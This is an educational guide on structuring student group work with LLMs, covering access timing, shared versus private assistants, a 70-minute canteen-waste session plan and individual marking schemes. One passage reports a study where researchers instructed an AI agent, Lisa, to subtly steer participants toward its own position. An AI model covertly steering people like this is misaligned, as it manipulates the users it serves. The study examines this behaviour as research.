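| Lead-and-Reveal | Say what the next step should be | No significant gain in unaided scores (Kazemitabaar and colleagues) | 1.8 times as long as plain AI | Guess until the answer appears |
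| Trace-and-Predict | Predict what the code will do | No significant gain in unaided scores (Kazemitabaar and colleagues) | 2.7 times as long; higher cognitive load | Run the code elsewhere and copy the value |
| Code puzzle | Put scrambled lines in order | No significant gain in unaided scores (Kazemitabaar and colleagues) | 1.8 times as long as plain AI | Follow the hint arrows |
| Inserted errors | Find and fix mistakes | No significant gain in unaided scores (Kazemitabaar and colleagues) | Confusion and frustration | Press the hint button until it gives the correction |
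| Explanation before use | Explain parts of the output | No significant gain in unaided scores (Kazemitabaar and colleagues) | Time; some questions seem obvious | Paste the question into a second chatbot |
| Assumptions | Say what a step takes for granted | Less overreliance than WhatIf, but not significantly less than no prompt (Ghosh and colleagues) | No significant rise in cognitive load | Pick any option for the easiest step |
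| WhatIf | Say what would happen if a key step failed | Highest overreliance of the four versions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Interrupts some people's thinking | Write that the result "would be worse" |
| LLM asks questions | Develop your own idea by answering | Better ideas than working alone; no unaided test (Maier and colleagues) | About as much effort as working alone | Have a second chatbot answer the questions |
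| No copy button | Retype the code | Comments from a few users (*Flowcode*) | Slower work | Select the text by hand or take a screenshot |

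## Planning a group session with an LLM

A teacher planning a group session must decide when students may use the LLM, who sees its answers, and what each student must do before the group accepts one. Experiments with groups offer some guidance on the first two decisions. On the third, no published experiment appears to have tested a cognitive forcing function in student groups that share an LLM. The main experiments on forcing functions tested people working alone, so applying their results to group work is an inference. The 70-minute plan below marks the steps that rely on this inference.

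### Opening the LLM before or after the choice

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test, with 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university. The teams had 40 minutes to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. They spent 15 minutes looking for ideas, 15 choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 checking the result. Each member could question the LLM DeepSeek V3.2 in a private panel, which the researchers opened at different stages for different teams. Four raters who didn't know which teams had used the LLM scored the products' creativity, mostly on seven-point scales.

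| When the team had the LLM | Ideas written down before choosing | Students' own ideas among them | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.39 |
| Only while looking for ideas | 19.8 | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| Only while choosing | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.52 |

Teams that had the LLM only while looking for ideas produced more creative products than teams that had it only while choosing among ideas or not at all. Teams that had it throughout did as well as the first group. Having it only while choosing brought no significant gain over not having it. If only the product matters, students should have the LLM before they choose, so that they compare its ideas with the others.

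But the students' own ideas fell by two-thirds. That figure may overstate the drop, because the researchers counted only ideas in students' written drafts and credited the LLM with any idea that also appeared in its answers, even if a student had thought of it independently. The researchers didn't test the students without the LLM, so the experiment can't show what the students missed by writing less.

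A teacher who wants students to think first can learn the most from the teams that got the LLM late. They worked for 15 minutes without it, yet only 11% of their early ideas reached the final submission, compared with 32% in teams that never had the LLM. They also used 29% of their requests to ask for new ideas, although their instructions at that stage were to choose among the ones they already had. Working without the LLM first therefore didn't ensure that students kept their own ideas once they could use it. But this wasn't a test of a forcing function, because students didn't have to write anything to unlock the LLM or explain why they were dropping an idea.

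Huang and colleagues also showed some teams a warning under every answer that the AI might be inaccurate and that they should discuss its ideas with teammates. The share of sentences in the submission that closely matched the LLM's text fell from 65% to 47%, with no significant change in creativity. A warning is easy to add, so it may be worth including, but nearly half the sentences still closely matched the LLM's text.

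These results suggest having students in a practice session write alone, then consult the LLM, then choose, although the researchers didn't test that exact order. *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), which describes group activities with AI for 140 engineering students, also reports that the timing of AI use affected learning, but its evidence comes from surveys and observation.

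### Five teams that wrote first

Shaer, Cooper and colleagues tried an early version of this order in a classroom (*AI-Augmented Brainwriting*, 2024). In February 2023, 16 students on an interaction design course worked in five teams for 70 minutes to find project ideas. They had to design a physical device for people who work or study on the move.

Team members first wrote ideas separately on a shared online whiteboard. They worked in three-minute rounds of at least three ideas, until everyone had written at least six. Each team then used GPT-3 together, pasted GPT-3's ideas onto the board and built new ideas from the combined set. Finally, the teams discussed which ideas were best and developed those with GPT-3's help. After the session, each team chose one project for the semester.

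| | Students' ideas | GPT-3's ideas | Joint ideas | Source of the chosen project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 20 | 4 | 2 | Students and GPT-3 |
| Team 2 | 18 | 11 | 11 | GPT-3 |
| Team 3 | 17 | 2 | 0 | Students and GPT-3 |
| Team 4 | 24 | 6 | 6 | Students and GPT-3 |
| Team 5 | 18 | 6 | 3 | Students and GPT-3 |
| Total | 97 | 29 | 22 | |

GPT-3 supplied 29 of the 148 ideas (20%) and contributed to another 22. Yet all five projects drew on it, and one, a pillow that tracks the user's posture, came from it alone.

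Counting ideas understates GPT-3's influence because it gives every idea the same weight, and most ideas are never pursued. This is clearest in Team 3, where GPT-3 supplied only two of the 19 ideas, but the team's project combined a student's idea for a desk that stays steady on bumpy rides with GPT-3's idea of building in a wireless router. The count also leaves out changes to ideas a team already had. One student recalled that GPT-3 had led the team to make its project more "community-oriented". A teacher who keeps an idea record should therefore trace separately how the chosen idea developed.

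The projects may make GPT-3 seem more influential than it was. The students had to use it to develop their favourite ideas, and the course taught them to work with AI, so a project with no trace of GPT-3 would have been surprising.

Each of the 16 students had to write at least six ideas first, for a minimum of 96, and together they wrote 97. Three of the five teams wrote exactly 18 or 24, the minimum for three or four people. The total shows that students met a quota, but it is little evidence of how hard they thought or whether writing first kept them thinking for themselves.

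The study also had no comparison group. To find out whether writing first prevents dependence, Shaer and colleagues would have needed other teams that could use GPT-3 from the start, and an unaided test for both groups. Without these, we can't rule out that students who wrote first leaned on GPT-3 just as heavily afterward, or that students with GPT-3 from the start would have written as many ideas of their own.

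### Private assistant, shared tool or participant

Each student can have a private assistant, the group can share one screen, or the LLM can join the discussion and contribute unprompted.

Private assistants make it easy for an LLM's idea to enter the group's work without discussion. In the product design experiment, when teams had the LLM only while choosing, 9.6% of the points in its answers ended up in the submission without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9% when teams had it only while looking for ideas. The students could talk only through the chat, so teammates had no chance to question those points before they went into the document.

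#### An LLM that runs the discussion

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, compared private and shared help directly. They recruited 414 people online and asked them, in 138 groups of three, to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. In this hidden-profile task, each member knew something the others didn't, and the group had to combine that knowledge to find the best candidate.

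For every candidate, each member saw four shared attributes and two that nobody else saw. The group therefore had ten attributes per candidate, six of them private. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's sheet pointed to a different person. Members discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes and then voted separately.

Some groups had help from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, which followed the conversation without seeing the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wrote to each member privately in some groups and to the whole group in others.

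The share of groups that chose the best candidate was 32.6% without the LLM and 56.5% with it, whether its messages were private or shared. But a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the LLM were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from groups agreeing more often rather than from more people working out the right answer.

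Groups with shared messages revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private attributes of the best candidate, significantly more than the 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private messages revealed 1.9, not significantly more than groups without help. People also rated the shared LLM higher on seven of eight questions, including how well it encouraged them to share information. One person with a private LLM disliked that it "had different responses for every group member".

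The LLM didn't make contributions more equal, though. Members' shares of the words in the chat were about as uneven with it as without it. That matters to a teacher who hopes prompts from an LLM will get a free-rider working. The members were also strangers making a single decision online, whereas students in most groups know each other and want to stay on good terms afterwards.

An earlier experiment, first released in 2025, had a less encouraging result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. This was also a hidden-profile task, but every member's sheet favoured the same wrong city. Some groups had no help, some saw a written reminder to share what they knew, and the rest had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, who knew none of the facts about the cities.

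| Help | Every member added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| LLM facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The LLM brought more people into the discussion, and groups with it mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, but they didn't choose better. In 63% of the groups with the LLM, adding up the good and bad points members had mentioned would have led to the best city, but only 23% chose it. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people kept favouring the city that had looked best on their own sheet.

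The newer LLM could play devil's advocate and chose when to write, whereas the older one wrote every 90 seconds. Either difference might explain why only the newer one improved decisions. The newer experiment's easier starting point might also explain it, since members who favour different candidates have to discuss them. For a classroom, the older experiment suggests that students can share everything they know and still not weigh it, so they need a separate step for weighing it.

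Unlike the chatbot in the canteen, both LLMs managed the discussion and couldn't supply the answer. Studies of them therefore provide little evidence about what happens when an LLM suggests ideas to everyone.

#### Three seats for the same agent

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* covers an LLM that does supply ideas. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held three discussions by video call with Lisa, a talking AI agent. In the Roundtable layout, Lisa appeared at the table and could speak at any time. In the Peripheral layout, Lisa waited outside the table until someone invited it in. In the Breakout layout, each person had to leave the shared call and talk to Lisa in a private room. The researchers had instructed Lisa to subtly steer people towards its own position.

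When people consulted Lisa in a private room, they usually agreed first on what to ask, and they brought back only what seemed relevant. They also missed some of its steering. Lisa praised an idea and attached its own agenda to it, and the person carried both back to the discussion. Some used Lisa to prepare arguments against their partner.

When Lisa was at the table, pairs challenged it together, and one person's doubts encouraged the other to speak up. But they also treated it like a colleague, inviting it to talk during silences and hesitating to interrupt it in front of each other. In the Peripheral layout, pairs often came up with ideas before inviting Lisa in, but most then left it at the table until the end, even when it annoyed them. Giving students permission to close a chatbot may not be enough, so the plan below sets a time for closing it.

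The loafing result is weaker evidence for Roundtable than it first seemed. It concerns only the member of each pair to whom the researchers had assigned a strong opinion. The paper reports χ²(2) = 5.76 and a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual limit of 0.05. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is *e*^(−χ²/2), which here is about 0.056, just above the limit. The same formula reproduces the p-values of the paper's four other results of this type, so one of the two numbers for loafing is probably a misprint.

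The paper is also inconsistent about which layouts differed. According to the text, loafing was lower in Roundtable than in both other layouts, but according to a chart caption, it was lower in Roundtable and Peripheral than in Breakout. Groups can't rely on this result to choose a layout.

#### One shared screen

For a practice session, a single shared screen seems best. Teammates can question each suggestion as it arrives, and the lecturer can see where it came from. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) reports that sharing one AI supported learning and reduced overreliance in pairs of programmers, though a personal AI was sometimes useful for exploring other ideas. A private assistant may suit students who are afraid to try out an idea in front of others. An LLM that takes part in the discussion makes more sense as a facilitator than as a source of ideas, at least until someone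 tests both roles with students.

### A 70-minute plan for four students

Suppose Ines, Tom, Farah and Jonas have 70 minutes to choose one way to cut waste in the canteen. Their lecturer wants them to practise both finding and judging ideas.

| Minutes | What the students do | Laptop | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Read the brief and a fact sheet that differs for each student | Closed | Inference from group experiments |
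| 5–17 | Write ideas alone, in silence | Closed | Group experiments for the number of ideas; inference from individuals for dependence |
| 17–22 | Commit to one idea each, with a reason and a doubt | Closed | Inference from individuals |
| 22–32 | Read each other's ideas and look for gaps | Closed | Common practice in brainwriting |
| 32–44 | Ask the LLM for what is missing | Open, visible to all | Group experiments on timing |
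| 44–52 | Answer one forcing question each, in writing, then read the answers out | Closed | Inference from individuals |
| 52–70 | Choose one idea and give reasons | Closed | Group experiments show the problem; the remedy is untested |

In the first five minutes, each student gets a sheet with different facts. Ines's lists what people leave on their plates, Tom's gives the weight of each day's waste, Farah's has the food storage rules, and Jonas's shows when staff are available. This setup borrows from the hidden-profile task. The group has more need of Tom's effort if only he knows that Fridays produce the most waste. If the students already know the canteen well, it is simpler to give everyone the same brief.

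In **minutes 5–17**, students write down ideas alone, without the LLM. Nobody has to wait to speak, and each student gets some practice while there is nothing to copy. The step lasts 12 minutes regardless of how many ideas a student writes, because students can treat a quota as a target, as Shaer and colleagues' students seem to have done. A beginner with nothing to write could list questions about the canteen instead. If the lecturer cares only about the final proposal, the group could open the LLM at this point, but it would probably lose most of the students' own ideas.

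In minutes 17–22, each student commits to their best idea and writes down why it would work and what might make it fail. Jonas might choose smaller plates, because people leave food they didn't want, and add that some may come back for seconds. The group can later compare the LLM's suggestions with these written reasons. Writing down a possible weakness is meant to keep students from spending the rest of the session defending their own ideas.

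Students may still abandon a good idea after committing to it. In the meal experiment, many people who had decided first probably gave up a correct answer when they saw the AI's wrong one. The group therefore has to return to these four ideas at the end. Students who are nervous about criticism can post their ideas without names and give the lecturer a signed copy.

**Minutes 22–32.** The students read all the ideas, combine them into the group's own list without duplicates, and look for what is missing. They might notice that nobody has suggested anything about how the kitchen plans its portions, which would give them a specific question for the LLM. A group that is short of time can read the lists silently and skip the discussion.

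The students use the LLM in **minutes 32–44**. Before anyone types, they agree on a request, such as ten ideas about planning portions in no more than 20 words each. Ten ideas of that length total at most 200 words, which take less than a minute to read. Reading three replies as long as those in the classroom debates would take about eight of the 12 minutes.

Students take turns typing requests, so that nobody becomes the group's permanent "AI user". The group labels every LLM suggestion it keeps. Instead of adding its own ideas, the LLM can ask questions about the students' ideas, which gives them more practice but fewer new directions.

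In minutes 44–52, the group picks four of the LLM's suggestions, and each student takes one. They spend four minutes writing separate answers to the question "What does this suggestion take for granted about our canteen, and how could we check?" Each student then has one minute to read out their answer. If Ines gets the suggestion to leave hot dishes out overnight, she has to name an assumption that Farah can check against the storage rules, such as that the food will still be safe.

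Each student has to answer the question because teammates may leave checking to one another. Nizamani and colleagues, who found that students tested code less in teams than in homework, suggest that checking may need more explicit support in group work. The question adapts the Assumptions prompt from Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, where its advantage over no prompt was not significant. The earlier table lists alternative techniques for code and drafts.

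Giving each student a different suggestion makes sense while the group doesn't know where the problem is. Suppose four students have four suggestions, one of which is faulty, and a student who examines the faulty one has a 40% chance of noticing. With one student on each suggestion, the group has a 40% chance of catching the fault. If all four examine the same suggestion, chosen at random, they have a one-in-four chance of picking the faulty one and then an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of noticing the fault, so their overall chance is 22%.

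If the group already has a clear favourite, it is better for all four to examine it. The 87% figure depends on them thinking independently, which is another reason for them to write before talking.

**In minutes 52–70, the group chooses an idea.** Each student first takes two minutes to write down a choice and a reason. The group then has 12 minutes to discuss and four to write up the decision. The write-up includes the chosen idea, its source, the main reason for it and the best objection to it, plus one line on why the group kept or dropped each of the four ideas from the commitment step.

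This step is long because in the city experiment, just over half the groups mentioned facts that favoured the best city, but only about a quarter of all groups chose it. The laptop stays closed so that the students practise choosing. Huang and colleagues' teams did just as well when they kept the LLM throughout, so students don't need to close the laptop to maintain the quality of their work. If a good decision matters more than practice, the LLM could play devil's advocate during the discussion, but then the students would have less reason to look for objections themselves.

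The plan produces several pieces of writing from each student. Whether any of them should count towards an individual mark is a separate decision.

### How the plan goes wrong

If the laptop opened as soon as everyone had six ideas, students might write token ones such as "posters", "more bins" and "smaller portions" to get to the LLM sooner. Opening it at minute 32 regardless removes that incentive, but Tom could still write "posters" and wait without thinking any further. The commitment step makes this slightly harder, because he has to explain why posters would work in this canteen. The lecturer can walk round during those five minutes and ask a student with a vague reason to use something from the fact sheet.

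One member may answer for everybody. Farah has the storage rules and writes quickly, so the others may let her dictate all four answers. Separate suggestions and silent writing make it more obvious if she does. If the group reads the answers out in seating order, nobody has to call on Tom by name. The LLM facilitator in the city experiment often addressed quiet members directly. Some found this helpful, but one felt "a bit pressured".

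Private phone use is harder to prevent. During the silent writing, Tom can copy six good ideas from a chatbot in his own handwriting. The lecturer would record them as his, and the group would later compare one set of LLM suggestions with another. Having students write on paper with their phones in their bags helps in a classroom, but not in an online session. The fact sheets help a little because a generic answer won't include the fact that Fridays are the worst day, though Tom could type that into the chatbot too. Asking him to explain an idea may expose copying, but a student who has read the chatbot's answer carefully can explain it without having thought of it.

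The discussion can also run out of time. An LLM can always produce another list, so the step with the laptop is the most likely to overrun. Even an LLM acting as a facilitator takes up time. The one in the city experiment sent an average of seven messages of 79 words each. Reading them would take more than two of the group's ten minutes, and some participants felt rushed.

The lecturer should therefore close the laptops at minute 44, even if a group is halfway through a request. If the session starts ten minutes late, the group can save five minutes by reading the lists silently and another five by cutting the LLM step from 12 minutes to seven, which leaves all 18 minutes for the choice. If classes last 50 minutes, the lecturer can run the first 22 minutes of the plan in one session and the other 48 in the next, although students can then ask an LLM about their ideas in between.

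## Making individual contributions visible and marked

A forcing function acts only on the person who has to complete it. Suppose the canteen chatbot won't show any suggestions until somebody types in what the group has missed so far. If Ines types the answer, she has to think about it, but Tom doesn't, because the suggestions will appear for him too.

Giving each student a separate question, as in the 70-minute plan, means Tom at least has to write something. But if all four students get the same mark for the final proposal, a careless answer will barely lower his. He needs a reason to try, which the chatbot can't provide.

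### Incentives before interfaces

In *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, Dickinson and Marshall (2026) argue that incentives are the main problem. They think students who let AI do their coursework are responding rationally to courses that no longer check whether students understand the work. If they are right, a better-designed chatbot will do little for students who have no reason to understand it.

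*Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report by the UK higher education site Wonkhe, calls for "accountability moments", when students know they will have to show their understanding without help, as in an exam or a conversation about their work. The report draws on a survey of 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions and focus groups with student representatives.

In one focus group, a maths student with an exam ahead used AI carefully. A computing student at the same university, whose module had only coursework, worked on "autopilot" and did badly. Wonkhe attributes the difference to the exam, but the two also studied different subjects. A computing student quoted elsewhere in the report, apparently the same one, said the module involved a lot of writing, which they weren't good at, and that could also explain the autopilot.

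A biomedical science student gave a more informative account by comparing their own behaviour across modules. Before an exam, this student argues with the AI and has it ask questions "until I can actually do it myself". For coursework, the student just wants help to finish. But this is one person's account, and the claim about accountability moments rests on the focus groups. In the survey, students who thought their course mainly rewarded outputs used AI about twice as much as those who felt it valued thinking, but this is only a correlation.

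Wonkhe's respondents may also be unusual. Wonkhe distributed the survey through students' unions that subscribe to its services. Among students who felt most strongly that they belonged to a community, 51% said they didn't use AI for assessments, as did 33% of those who felt it least. By contrast, the *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, found that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work. Wonkhe also surveyed postgraduates and may have worded its question differently, but the gap is large.

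Experiments on pay give the incentive argument mixed support. In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more. But payment schemes made no significant difference to how much writers used ChatGPT in the study by Atzori and colleagues. A mark might get Tom to examine a suggestion, but he may still need the question about assumptions to find what is wrong with it, because an incentive doesn't show a student what to check.

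### When people know their effort is measurable

In 1981, Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané extended their shouting experiments to test whether people loaf because nobody can tell how hard they are trying. They gave each person a microphone and said it would measure that person's own noise, even in a group. People then shouted as hard in groups as they did alone. In a second experiment, people who believed nobody could ever measure their individual output made little effort even when they shouted alone. People seem to have loafed because their individual effort couldn't be identified, rather than because they were in a group.

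Brainstorming shows a similar but weaker pattern. The schoolboys in Diehl and Stroebe's experiment produced about 30% more ideas when they expected individual assessment.

A microphone can measure how much each person contributes to a group's shouting because nobody can shout for someone else, but a student can put their name on a chatbot's ideas. Identifying each person's contribution may also not be enough if their effort seems unnecessary, since Kerr and Bruun found free-riding even though the experimenters could see everyone's performance.

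Latane and colleagues had earlier compared two kinds of communal farming. On Soviet collective farms, families could keep what they grew on small private plots, which took up less than 1% of the country's farmland but produced more than a fifth of the value of its farm output. Israel's kibbutzim, however, produced 22% of the country's eggs with 16% of its chickens. Neither comparison is a fair test, because private plots may have grown more valuable produce and kibbutzim may have had better equipment. Still, the kibbutzim suggest that shared work doesn't always lead to loafing, so a group that cares about its project may not need individual marks.

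### Names and unusual ideas

Students who know that somebody will judge their ideas may keep the odd ones to themselves. Jonas, for example, might think of keeping pigs behind the canteen but write "smaller portions" instead. In one of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, people working separately produced about a third fewer ideas when they expected to be assessed individually.

Wöllner, Schweisfurth and Brem (2026), in *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance*, tested a compromise. They asked 216 students at a German and a Dutch university to think of up to ten new products or services for students. Everyone worked alone, under one of three sets of instructions:

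- The judges would never learn who had written which idea.
- The judges would see the names, and the authors of the top three ideas would be announced.
- The judges wouldn't see the names, but the authors of the top three ideas would be announced afterwards.

The number, novelty and usefulness of the ideas did not differ significantly between the three groups. Novelty ratings for named and anonymous students differed by only about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, so there was no sign that being named made students more cautious. However, the judges agreed poorly about novelty for about half of the students, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

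In a second experiment, 192 students worked under all three sets of instructions in turn, and GPT-4 rated their ideas. This time, the compromise produced the most novel ideas, 0.43 points above the anonymous condition and 0.28 above the named one. But it did not work in the way the researchers had expected, because students reported more free-riding and more fear of judgment under the compromise than when they were fully anonymous. Having seen all three sets of instructions, they may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

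Wöllner and colleagues write that they collected their data before generative AI was widely available, but recruitment for the first experiment continued until February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Some students may therefore have used ChatGPT.

For group projects, a bigger limitation is that these students had no shared result to free-ride on and no course mark at stake. They reported little fear, averaging 2.8 out of 7 in the first experiment. A mark would give them more reason both to try and to worry. A lecturer can reduce the worry by giving credit for the reasoning behind an idea, so that a well-argued case for pigs earns as much as one for smaller portions.

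### How much credit is enough?

The earlier example of four students and an LLM shows how large an individual reward has to be. With an LLM that finds a good idea 80% of the time, a fourth worker adds 0.0125 to the group's chance of success but loses 0.03 in effort. That student will work only if

0.0125 + individual credit ≥ 0.03

so the credit must be worth at least 0.0175. It can come from marks for the student's own work, from the value the student places on learning, or from both.

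A better LLM makes the fourth student's work less useful to the group, so the credit has to be larger. If the LLM succeeds with probability *q*, the minimum credit is 0.03 − (1 − *q*)/16, which is about 0.027 for an LLM that succeeds 95% of the time and 0.03 for one that never fails. Credit that fully offsets the student's effort is therefore enough however good the LLM becomes.

This can be a very small number of marks. If the group's success is worth 40 marks to each student, 0.0175 of that is 0.7 of a mark. But the effort in this example is equivalent to losing only 1.2 marks, and the figure would be far higher for a project that takes up evenings and weekends.

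The calculation also assumes that only students who work get the credit. Suppose Tom can get it by pasting in an LLM's idea, which takes 0.005 in effort and adds nothing to the group's chance of success. Compared with doing nothing, working gains him the credit minus 0.0175, and pasting gains him the credit minus 0.005. Pasting is better for him by 0.0125 however large the credit is, so raising the credit won't get him to work.

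Checking can change that. If the lecturer questions one student in four, and anyone who pasted loses the credit, Tom loses a quarter of the credit on average by pasting. That average loss has to be at least 0.0125, so the credit must be at least 0.05, or two marks out of the 40. If the lecturer questions everyone, 0.0175 is enough again. Both figures assume that questioning always exposes pasting and never penalises a student who did the work but was too nervous to explain it.

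### Four ways to find out who did what

Students in Wonkhe's survey trusted group work less than any other format to show what they had learned. Focus groups suggested this was because a shared product hides what each person understood. The table compares four ways to make individual work visible in a class of 80 students split into 20 groups.

| Method | How to run it | Cost | How an LLM can defeat it |
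|---|---|---|---|
| Individually marked parts | Each student hands in a separate piece of work | 80 pieces to mark as well as the 20 group products | It writes the student's part |
| Peer ratings | Students rate each other's contributions, and the lecturer adjusts the group mark | A few minutes per student; disputes | Teammates give a student credit for its ideas |
| Contribution logs | Students record meetings, decisions and edits, and the lecturer checks in | 5 hours for one 15-minute meeting per group | It writes the entries, or the student pastes in its text |
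| Short oral questioning | Each student explains part of the work | 6 hours 40 minutes at 5 minutes each | It feeds the student answers, if the conversation is online |

#### Individually marked parts

Dividing a project into parts gives everyone something to do, but each student may then understand only their own part. Francis and colleagues describe a remedy called the jigsaw, in which each student takes one component, works on it with students from other teams who have the same one, and then teaches it to their own team. Farah would study food storage with the other teams' storage experts, then explain the rules to Ines, Tom and Jonas.

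Detailed marking criteria can make it easier for an LLM to do a student's part. One student told Wonkhe that they gave an LLM the assignment brief and marking criteria, had it work out a structure, and then filled that in. Criteria that ask about a decision the group made help only a little, as the fact sheets do.

#### Peer ratings

Online tools such as WebPA and Buddycheck collect students' ratings of their teammates and use them to adjust each student's mark. If half of the group mark is adjustable, a student whose contribution is rated at half the average might get half of the adjustable part. Francis and colleagues cite research finding that students are well placed to judge their peers, and recommend anonymous forms so that students can be honest.

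LLMs may make those judgments harder, since members of Kamada and colleagues' brainstorming groups seemed to lose track of who was trying when they used one. Peer ratings may still identify a student who never turned up, but they are a poor way to tell Farah's careful checking from careless pasting. They can also leave conscientious students to police their teammates' AI use, and according to Wonkhe, group work already places that burden on them.

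#### Contribution logs

A wiki or shared document records who made each edit, and a meeting log shows who attended. Francis and colleagues suggest that instructors make the log a small part of the mark, so that students keep it up, and meet each team for 15 minutes once or twice during a long project. An instructor who meets a team in week three can find out that a student has done nothing while there is still time for that student to start.

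Edit histories show who put text into a document but not who wrote it. Activity logs have the same weakness as a research measure. The lecturer could ask students to label what came from an LLM, but students may not do this honestly if they expect to lose marks. A languages student told Wonkhe that they avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect their mark. Students are more likely to label honestly if the lecturer promises not to deduct marks for the labels and gives credit for good reasons for keeping, changing or rejecting the LLM's suggestions.

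#### Short oral questioning

Wonkhe recommends that students account for their work in person at least once in every module, and suggests a five-minute conversation during a tutorial. For the canteen project, the lecturer might ask Tom why the group rejected the LLM's second suggestion, or what would change if Fridays were no longer the worst day. Questioning one student from each group, chosen at random on the day, would cut the time from 6 hours 40 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes and still give everyone a reason to prepare.

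A student can use an LLM to practise for face-to-face questioning, but doing so is a form of studying. This method is therefore the hardest of the four to get around, though an examiner can still miss a student who has learned to explain ideas that came from the LLM.

It also has the clearest downside for students. One mature student told Wonkhe that many classmates had found an interview-style assessment distressing, and that writing reflected the student's own knowledge better than speaking did. But every focus group participant Wonkhe asked said that explaining something to another student felt empowering. These participants were student representatives, who may be more confident speakers than their classmates, and they were talking about helping a peer rather than being marked. Wonkhe recommends unmarked practice beforehand and alternatives for students who can't perform well under pressure.

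Students should also be able to bring notes. In the survey, 38% admitted they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources. Some of them may have understood the work and forgotten the details.

### A marking scheme for the canteen project

Suppose the group's proposal earns 70 out of 100. Under a shared mark, all four students get 70. The lecturer could instead base 50% of each student's mark on the proposal, 20% on what the student wrote during the session and 30% on a five-minute conversation.

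| | Proposal (50%) | Own writing (20%) | Conversation (30%) | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70 | 75 | 70 | 71 |
| Tom | 70 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Farah | 70 | 70 | 60 | 67 |
| Jonas | 70 | 60 | 70 | 68 |

Tom's mark falls from 70 to 45, while the others' marks change by no more than three. He still gets 35 marks from a proposal he did nothing for. If the pass mark is 40, he passes, unless the lecturer also requires students to pass the individual parts.

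Suppose Tom secretly copies his written answers from a chatbot on his phone and gets 75 for them. His final mark rises to 56. To raise it much further, he has to do better in the conversation. If he studies the copied answers well enough to get 60 there, he finishes with 68. He has learned something about canteen waste, but he still hasn't practised coming up with ideas.

The scheme can also penalise a student who did the work. If Jonas gets so nervous that he scores 40 in the conversation instead of 70, he loses nine marks. The lecturer could let him answer the same questions in writing, in a room without a laptop or phone.

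A larger individual share would reduce what Tom gains from the others' work, but it would also give them less reason to help him. If the proposal counted for nothing, Farah would lose no marks by keeping the storage rules to herself.
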